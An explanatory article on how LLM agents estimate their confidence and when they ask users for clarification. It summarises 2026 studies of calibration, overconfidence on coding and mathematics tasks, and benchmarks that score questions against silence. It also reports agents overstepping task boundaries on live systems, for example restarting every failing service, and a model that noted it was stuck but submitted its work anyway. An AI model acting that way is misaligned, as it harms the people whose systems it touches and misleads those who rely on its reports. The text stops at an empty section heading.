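A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The most direct way to measure its confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The product is the chance that the model would write exactly those words, which is not the same as the chance that the answer is right. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer but have different probabilities. Long answers get low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one.

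P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), avoids this. The developer gives the model a question with its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". Both methods need access to the token probabilities, which companies often restrict. In a task with many steps, neither method accounts for information the model doesn't have yet, such as an error message from a website or the fact that someone else has just booked a room.

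A developer can instead ask the model to state its chance of success as a number. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks, describes a typical procedure. The model sees only the task instruction and returns a probability between 0 and 1, and the researchers average five answers. This works with any model and takes very little compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of stated numbers. Models tend to give high, round figures, which change with the wording of the prompt and can drift toward what the user seems to want to hear. A stated number may also match success rates on average without reflecting how the model arrived at a particular answer. When the model gives the number before a long task, it is predicting its own future steps and how the tools will respond.

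A developer can estimate confidence without asking the model to introspect, by measuring agreement across repeated samples. They draw, say, 20 answers to the same question and calculate the share that match the one the agent would give. If 17 match, the confidence is 0.85. This measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. For text, researchers usually group the samples by meaning before counting. Lin and colleagues point out that grouping is harder for actions, because two different database queries may return the same records, and the same request to a website may return different results an hour later. Sampling a whole task 20 times also takes 20 times as much computation, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated just to measure agreement.

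The last method is to train a predictor on past cases with known outcomes. The predictor may be a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), or the model itself, trained to give more accurate estimates of its chance of success. It measures how much a case resembles earlier failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent in text-based games for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A scheduling agent with the same limitation might learn that vague lunch invitations are risky without noticing that a particular booking has gone wrong. Lin and colleagues found no study that tested whether a classifier trained on factual questions also works on the actions in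 a long task.

### From single steps to a whole task

An agent could also state a confidence for each step and multiply them. With ten steps at 0.95 each, the product is 0.60. Lin and colleagues prove that the product can be wrong even if the confidence for every step is calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps, both have to succeed, and each succeeds half the time. A confidence of 0.5 for each step is calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But if both steps depend on whether the agent has picked the right Bob from the address book, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is 0.5. If the second step can succeed only when the first fails, the true chance is zero, even though the confidence for each step is still 0.5.

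Multiplying a model's confidence in each step also compounds any overconfidence. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, and between 0.36 and 0.53 when the confidences for the four answers were multiplied. In the one condition where the model's mistakes were measurably correlated, overconfidence on single answers contributed almost ten times as much to the calibration error of the product as the correlation did. Correlation can matter more with real agents. On simulated household tasks, multiplying the true success rates for the first 20 steps gave 49%, but agents completed all 20 without a wrong step in 62% of runs, because the errors were concentrated in the same runs.

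### Short questions

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that sufficiently large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts. But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, can worsen the calibration of the model's token probabilities.

More recent assistants can nevertheless do well when they state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Some questions required spatial reasoning or careful arithmetic. Others asked for a specific word in a well-known book, or for a fact that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. For each question, the model chose one of four answers and gave the probability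 that its choice was right.

The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human tester with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. On unknowable questions, the strong models generally gave a probability of 25%, but their guesses were right more often than that.

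The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which favors the models in this comparison. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The tester answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. Knowing which answers were doubtful therefore improved the tester's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by only 0.04. The comparison also included only one tester.

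Even on these questions, five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%. Within each generation, the larger model scored better, so a developer can't assume that a cheaper model from the same family is equally well calibrated. More reasoning helped GPT-5 only up to the standard setting, where it scored 0.117, compared with 0.141 at the low setting and 0.121 at the high one.

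### Programming tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied whole tasks rather than single answers. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. Each task requires a patch, a set of changes to existing code, and the patches averaged 107 lines in about four files. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, and automated tests checked whether each patch worked.

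A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. After 25%, 50% and 75% of the first agent's steps, it saw the work done so far. Once the work was finished, it reviewed the patch without running the tests. In another version of this review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

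| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

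With one exception, the average estimate was well above the success rate. The estimates also hardly distinguished tasks that would succeed from those that would fail, as the AUROC shows (0.5 is chance).

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| After 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
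| After 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Finished patch, standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks, with as few as 22 successes. The 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT's standard review and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude's. Both intervals are consistent with estimates that are no better than chance and with estimates that are moderately useful. The overconfidence is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

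For all three models, the estimate before the work had a higher AUROC than the standard review of the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. None of the differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimate beforehand was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

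During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. At each checkpoint, the average estimates for the two groups were within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points against 38. An agent that asks for help when its confidence drops would therefore interrupt the user about as often when the work was going well as when it was going badly. The falling estimates did improve calibration. GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints because its average estimate moved closer to the true success rate. But its estimates got no better at separating successful runs from failed ones, with the AUROC staying at 0.53.

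### Looking for bugs, and simple rescaling

Searching for bugs gave the best calibration of the reviews, reducing the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Reviewers with the standard prompt mostly noted what was good about a patch and seldom tried to prove it wrong. One patch that failed had added a missing field to a list of data that a library website fetches. The standard reviewer found this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer searching for bugs found that a later function would drop the field, and gave the patch 25%.

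Searching for bugs could improve calibration just by lowering every estimate. To check this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and faulty patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on faulty ones, so the search added almost no information about which patches were faulty. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates, improved GPT's calibration much more, reducing its expected calibration error to 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on faulty ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This suggests that the search found real faults with these two models, although neither difference is statistically significant. The search also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

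Rescaling doesn't improve discrimination, though. GPT's estimates have an AUROC of 0.58, so after rescaling, most of them would have to lie fairly close to its success rate of 35%. An agent that acts only when its estimate reaches 0.9 would therefore ask for a review of almost every patch.

A second opinion from another model helped little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about the agent's success for 87% of the tasks, counting an estimate above 50% as a yes, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. After a search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right. Favouritism toward a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about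 both sets of patches.

### What a gate at 0.7 would have let through

Suppose an agent submits a patch without asking if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise asks a person to review it. This threshold would be right if a review took 6 minutes and repairing a faulty patch took 20. Across all models and methods in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, 62% of the estimates on failing tasks were 0.7 or higher, so the agent would have submitted those faulty patches without asking. The share was 72% for the standard review method and 45% for the bug-search method. Low estimates on successful tasks were much rarer, with 11% below 0.3.

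The average success rate of the three models was 28%, so out of 100 patches, 72 would be faulty and the gate would accept about 45 of these. Even if it also accepted all 28 working patches, only 38% of the accepted patches would work, well below the 70% threshold. Repairing the 45 faulty patches would take 900 minutes, while reviewing all 73 accepted patches would take 438 minutes, assuming that a review always leads to a working patch. A person may miss the fault too, but the reviews would have to be quite poor before the gate became the better policy.

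### Confidence during longer runs

Lin and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success at every step, and compared these estimates with a very simple formula that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. They used two tasks. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several articles, and the agent had at most six steps, in which it could search for an article or give its final answer. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. The table gives the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate among runs still in progress, so positive figures mean overconfidence.

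| Model and task | Success rate | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in a run. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 is probably failing, but the agents' stated chances of success did not reflect this nearly enough. Averaging over all steps can hide the problem. Qwen2.5-32B had an overall ECE of 0.125 because its early underconfidence partly offset its late overconfidence. Recalibrating all steps together reduced the ECE to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence.

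Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the experiment, answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was twice as high, at 0.248. Its estimates ranked the runs better than the step count did, though the step count was almost useless on such short tasks. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates.

On ALFWorld, the step count predicted the outcome clearly better than the agent's own estimate. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so runs with a higher estimate were more likely to fail. These are small models, and a frontier model might do better on the same tasks. The comparison is easy to run, so developers who want to use stated confidence in a long task could first check whether it predicts the outcome better than the step count.

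The agents also stated their confidence in each action. This was too low on average, while their forecast for the whole task was too high late in the run, so a developer can't infer the error in one from the error in the other. Confidence also wasn't reliably low at the first mistake. On average, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama, and average confidence in that step was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. The agents later recovered in about six out of ten of these runs, but by then they had usually used too many of their 50 steps, and only 10% (Qwen) and 8% (Llama) of all runs with a wrong step ended in success. Asking the user would have helped most at the first mistake, when the agent had little doubt about its action.

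### Confidence across a conversation

An agent that asks several questions has to update its confidence after every answer, or it won't know when to stop asking. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested how well models do this with guessing games. The model received clues about an object or a city one at a time and guessed after each. For example, after learning that a city was inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, it might guess Bogor in Indonesia, although many other cities would fit.

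The researchers compared the model's stated numerical confidence, agreement across samples and P(True) with a new method, P(Sufficient). For P(Sufficient), they ask the model whether the clues so far are enough to make its guess the only possible answer, and use the probability of a yes as the confidence estimate. This matters when a request has several possible meanings, because an agent can guess the right one by luck before it has good reason to prefer it.

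The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy over the course of the games for the two largest of the four models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B, cities | Qwen2.5 72B, cities | Llama 3.1 70B, objects | Qwen2.5 72B, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 66 | 67 | 60 | 48 |
| Agreement across samples | 57 | 69 | 33 | 46 |
| P(True) | 80 | 58 | 68 | 42 |
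| P(Sufficient) | 5 | 28 | 13 | 46 |

P(Sufficient) was excellent for Llama on cities, but no better than the other methods for Qwen on objects. Average accuracy on the games was also low, at 16% to 34% in these four cases, which leaves a lot of room for overconfidence. On quiz questions that had a single answer from the start, agreement across samples was usually the best-calibrated method.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some clues with an empty exchange, in which the question was whether this was a valid hint and the answer was yes. A good measure of confidence should not change after such an exchange, but Qwen2.5 72B's P(True) rose from 52% to 67% on the city game. P(Sufficient) never rose significantly after an empty exchange, and for Llama 3.1 70B it fell from 14% to 3%. However, it did not reliably rise after a real clue either, and fell by 13 points for Qwen2.5 72B on the city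 game.

Confidence also changed when the researchers put the same clues into a short summary instead of a conversation. Accuracy stayed about the same, but P(Sufficient) for the smallest Qwen model dropped from 63% to 13% on the object game. An agent that summarises a long conversation to save space could therefore cross its threshold for acting even though its information about the request hasn't changed. The four models date from 2024, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

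### Newer models

Results from the second half of 2026 show little sign that the gap has narrowed on difficult tasks. The clearest figures come from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, computation and several copies running in parallel.

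The researchers removed 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already settled them or their wording was faulty. The model settled nine of the remaining 87 open conjectures, with proofs checked in the proof language Lean, but its probability estimates implied that it would settle about 54. Its average estimate was 61.7% and its success rate was 10.3%, a gap of 51 percentage points. The gaps in Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviews were between 34 and 55 points.

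| Stated probability | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0% |

The optimizer's curse probably explains part of this gap, because the model kept only problems with high estimates. Many of the failures resembled the plausible patches in the programming tasks, because the model had found a promising way to simplify the problem and treated it as nearly a proof. For example, the model reduced the conjecture with a 90% estimate to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

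The model's estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures than as probabilities. The AUROC was 0.71, higher than any in Kaddour and colleagues' main comparison, but it is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures for which it estimated at least a 0.75 chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. Someone with time for only a few problems would do well to start with those the model rated highest.

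At least one newer model also has difficulty with factual questions. In September 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, overconfidence kept the model from improving on its predecessor in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It declined to answer only 2% of the questions. This figure doesn't measure calibration, since a model that knew nearly everything could decline just as rarely, but it does show that greater ability need not make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know.

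These studies use different tasks, so they can't establish a trend from one model to the next. But they suggest that a model can rank its chances of success better and still give probabilities that are far too high for the ask-or-act rule. With a threshold of 0.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra would have gone ahead on nine of its conjectures and settled three.

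## Acting without asking on a misread request

A single confidence figure can mix the probability that the agent has understood what the user wants with the probability that it will succeed if it has. An agent that has picked the wrong Thursday for Bob's lunch can rightly be almost certain that its booking will go through.

### Understanding and ability

Let m be the probability that the agent has read the request correctly, and s the probability that it will succeed if it has. If a misread request always gives the wrong result, then

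p = m · s

Suppose there is a 65% chance that Bob meant this Thursday, and the agent completes 95% of the bookings it attempts. Then p is 0.65 × 0.95, or about 0.62. If a mistake wastes 20 minutes and a question takes 2, the threshold is 0.9, so the agent should ask. If it reports 0.95 instead, ignoring the chance that it misread the date, it books the lunch without asking, at an expected loss of 7.65 minutes.

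Asking which Thursday raises m to 1 but leaves s at 0.95, so an expected loss of 1 minute remains. The answer is therefore worth 6.65 minutes before the cost of asking. In general,

value of a clarifying answer = s · (1 − m) · L

Now swap the two figures, so that the agent is 95% sure of the day but completes only 65% of its bookings.

| | Unsure what the user wants | Unsure it can do the task |
|---|---|---|
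| Understanding, m | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Ability, s | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Confidence, p | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Expected loss from acting now | 7.65 minutes | 7.65 minutes |
| Expected loss after the answer | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
| Value of the answer | 6.65 minutes | 0.65 minutes |

The confidence is the same in both cases, but in the second, a 2-minute question about the day isn't worth asking. The agent should instead show the user a draft or hand the booking over. An agent that has only p can determine that it shouldn't act alone, but not which alternative to choose.

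An agent's own tests usually check whether its code works as the agent intended, not whether the agent understood the request. If the user wants a list of "top customers" by number of orders and the agent sorts them by revenue, the code can pass every test the agent writes for sorting by revenue.

### Asking the model for both figures

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts a model to give the two figures separately at every step. The model first rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means there is only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then proposes an action and rates its confidence that the action will make progress, given its current understanding. If the incompleteness rating is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for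 clarification.

The first rating is roughly 1 − m and the second roughly s, but Matsnev doesn't combine them or consider how bad a mistake or a question would be for the user. If the ratings were accurate probabilities and s were close to 1, a cutoff of 0.5 would be right only when a mistake is twice as bad as a question.

Matsnev tested five models on simulated online shopping and household chores, and made half the tasks incomplete. For example, a shopping request might omit the colour, or a chore might be to "put a mug somewhere". The F1 score combines the share of the agent's clarifying questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. In both baselines, the model gave only one confidence figure.

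| Average F1 over five models | Shopping | Chores |
|---|---|---|
| One figure | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One figure, with earlier figures kept in view | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Two figures | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking about every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that always asks catches every incomplete task, and half its questions are warranted, so the last row follows from the test's design. Using separate figures scored much higher than using one figure, but on average it scored much lower than always asking on the shopping tasks and barely higher on the chores. Scores also varied widely between models. On shopping, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 and asked on only about a tenth of the incomplete tasks.

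The second figure was still too high. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error was at least 0.24 for every method and set of tasks. The extra instructions may also have distracted the models. Average success over all the tests fell from 28.6% with one figure to 27.0% with two, which could be chance. But GPT-5.1's success on a set of simulated websites fell from 32% to 19%. In runs that failed only with the new prompt, Matsnev often found that the model deliberated at length about whether the request was complete, then thought little about the action.

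### A separate agent that looks for gaps

One way to avoid this competition for attention is to give the two judgments to different agents. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, have one agent explore and edit the code while another monitors the record of its work for signs that the instructions are incomplete. They tested this on real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with details missing from the descriptions. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

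| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete instructions, no questions | 54.8% |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Detector and coder | 69.4% |
| Complete instructions | just over 70% |

*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's analysis of the results, also reports how often the agents asked. The detector-and-coder system asked on 69% of the tasks, with about three questions per task. On the other 31% it solved 76.9%, compared with 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask, so it lost almost nothing by not asking on those tasks.

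That makes about 210 questions per 100 tasks for 14.6 more tasks solved, or about 14 questions for each extra success. At 2 minutes per question, the system saves the user time compared with never asking if a failed task loses the user more than about 29 minutes. This is plausible for a software problem, but not for a lunch booking. With the model Kimi K2.6, the same design also solved 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of the burden on the user.

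The detector still relies on a language model to identify when something is missing. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often misses necessary questions. On a different set of programming tasks, the rival method had a higher F1 with all four models tested.

### Removing details from long tasks

To measure how much agents lose by guessing, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that agents could already do and removed information from the instructions. The missing piece could be the goal, a constraint, an input such as the name of a file, or background that the agent needs to interpret the request. A language model scored each piece for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it, and ranked the pieces by

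criticality × (1 − guessability)

This is close to the expected loss from acting, (1 − p)L, with rough scores in place of probabilities and minutes.

Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. They classed a gap as critical if every run failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if agents reliably filled it in. They discarded alterations that had merely created a different valid task. For example, "find all users" is a complete request, even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

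The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on tasks that involve using software tools.

| Model | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 74% | 39% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 71% | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 68% | 40% | 77% |

All three models had succeeded on every task with full instructions. The drop is partly by design, because Pu and colleagues chose half of these altered tasks from those that agents had always failed. A more informative result is that the three models did better with two details missing than with one, provided they could ask. This may be because agents notice a large gap more easily than a small one, though the two groups also contain different tasks.

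Agents may find vague wording harder to notice than an omission. When Pu and colleagues replaced a file name with "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when the name was deleted, they sometimes realized they needed it. *AM-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence. Agents succeeded 12.5 percentage points less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. But the benchmark estimates that if they had received the information they asked for, they would have succeeded 5 points more often with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one.

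Guessing is more dangerous when the agent works on live systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 2,208 versions of instructions for software operations. Agents overstepped at least one boundary of the task in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. For example, an instruction to restart "the failing service" is ambiguous if three services are failing, and restarting all three could interrupt other people's work.

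### Scoring both questions and silence

An agent can find every gap in a request by asking about everything, so a fair test must also count needless questions. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half programming and half writing database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions that target a blocker.

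Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it resolves. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which resolve a blocker each. Precision is 4/50 = 0.08 and recall is 4/5 = 0.8. Ask-F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 0.145. Their ordinary average would be 0.44, so the harmonic mean penalises the excess questions much more heavily.

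But Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much of the user's time questions and mistakes take. A second agent that asks one question and resolves one blocker has an Ask-F1 of 0.33. If each question takes 2 minutes and each unresolved blocker takes 20, the first agent takes up 120 minutes of the user's time and the second takes up 82, so the score ranks them correctly. If each question takes only half a minute, the totals are 45 and 80.5 minutes, and the first agent is better despite its lower score.

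| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, programming | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

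The drop in success makes each decision look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each blocker, independent of the others, would resolve all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. Even so, no model resolved more than 38% of the blockers in the programming tasks.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed a gap, so their implicit estimate of m was too high. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures that Elfeki and colleagues classed as problems of alignment with the task, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better probability estimates would not fix these failures, because the agent didn't act on the doubt it had already expressed.

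*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) found a similar gap between doubt and action in agents that turn written briefs into designs for mechanical parts. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of the main model's remaining misreadings, but it also led to 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. If a mistake takes 20 minutes and a question takes 2, the corrections would save 120 minutes and the needless questions would waste 90. Letting the agent ask only about details it had labelled as assumptions stopped the needless questions. But it also lost three correct results, because the agent didn't ask about some of those assumptions.

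Elfeki and colleagues also showed that training can improve this behaviour. They rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker, and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a blocker, so the choice of rewards implies a view of how much unhelpful questions burden the user. They added a final reward based on the share of blockers found. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks, including tasks of the type it hadn't trained on.

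### Searching instead of asking

A confused agent may search for more information instead of asking the user. This is sensible if the answer is on the web, but no search can reveal which of two things the user meant. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that require several searches in a row. The questions contain 463 ambiguities in total.

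One question is about a game whose publisher also published the predecessor of an award-winning game by the studio Pathea. Two of Pathea's games have won awards. An agent that picks the wrong one can still find a real publisher and continue, with nothing to alert it to the mistake. If the agent asks which game is meant, a simulated user names the award.

Tao and colleagues compared nine models on 146 ambiguous steps that all of them reached.

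| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

If the figures are taken at face value, asking raises the agent's chance of being right by 37 percentage points, so a question is worthwhile if it burdens the user less than 37% as much as a mistake would. If a mistake loses the user 20 minutes, the question should take less than about 7. The advantage grows when several ambiguities follow one another. With three independent ambiguities, an agent that guesses gets all of them right 18% of the time, compared with 81% if it asks each time.

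However, the agents chose when to ask, so the groups may differ in difficulty. This matters most for the claim, repeated in The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, that searching repeatedly is worse than guessing. Harder steps probably lead to more searches, and for one model, MiniMax M2.7, guessing did worse than searching repeatedly. The advantage of asking is much larger and held for all nine models, though it depends on a simulated user who always has the right clue.

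Most agents seldom used that advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and then asked on 55% of the ambiguous steps and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro on 48%, but the other seven models did so on only 23% to 32%. A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised ten models' average F1 for detecting it from 0.45 to 0.65, but raised the share of correct final answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

Noticing an ambiguity and asking a good question about it are separate skills. Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 95% of them were on target. A developer could improve such a model just by getting it to ask more often. MiniMax M2.7 asked far more questions, but it also needs to ask better ones.

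### How quickly an answer loses its value

The same answer is usually worth less after the agent has built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. Then

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

For example, an agent might prepare a quarterly report without knowing that the user means fiscal quarters. If 30 of its first 40 actions depend on the wrong dates, at most a quarter of the answer's original value remains. This bound assumes the agent cannot undo those actions, which is often too pessimistic for documents or code.

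Gulati and colleagues measured the effect by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in 84 of LHAW's altered tasks, without letting them ask for it. They based these points on the number of actions each agent normally needed with full instructions. The table gives the share of cases with at least one success in three attempts.

| Missing information | Known from the start | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
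|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, using software tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, using software tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, programming | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, programming | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% the answer had lost about three-quarters of its value. On the programming tasks, even an answer after 90% of the work was much better than none. Some of these tasks were so short that every answer arrived at the first action, so the decline looks gentler than it is.

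Gulati and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that an answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer. Late answers helped with every kind of missing information in the programming tasks. The clearest exception in the table, inputs supplied after 90% of a tool task, is based on 28 model-task pairs, so the difference amounts to about two pairs.

They also ran 300 sessions of simulated office tasks with missing details, in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, but every session had missing details, so asking in about half of them was not clearly excessive.

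Judged by the tool tasks, both models asked about goals too late. It is less clear how much the delay hurt their performance, because the timing of an answer made little difference on the office tasks. Even agents with full instructions succeeded on fewer than 30% of those tasks.

Asking everything at the start isn't a complete solution either. In a test by Elfeki and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the blockers when it could read a database task but not inspect the database, and 63% when it could do both. An agent should ask about the goal early, inspect its environment before it commits to an approach, and ask again if it finds a new gap.

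### Two incidents from 2025

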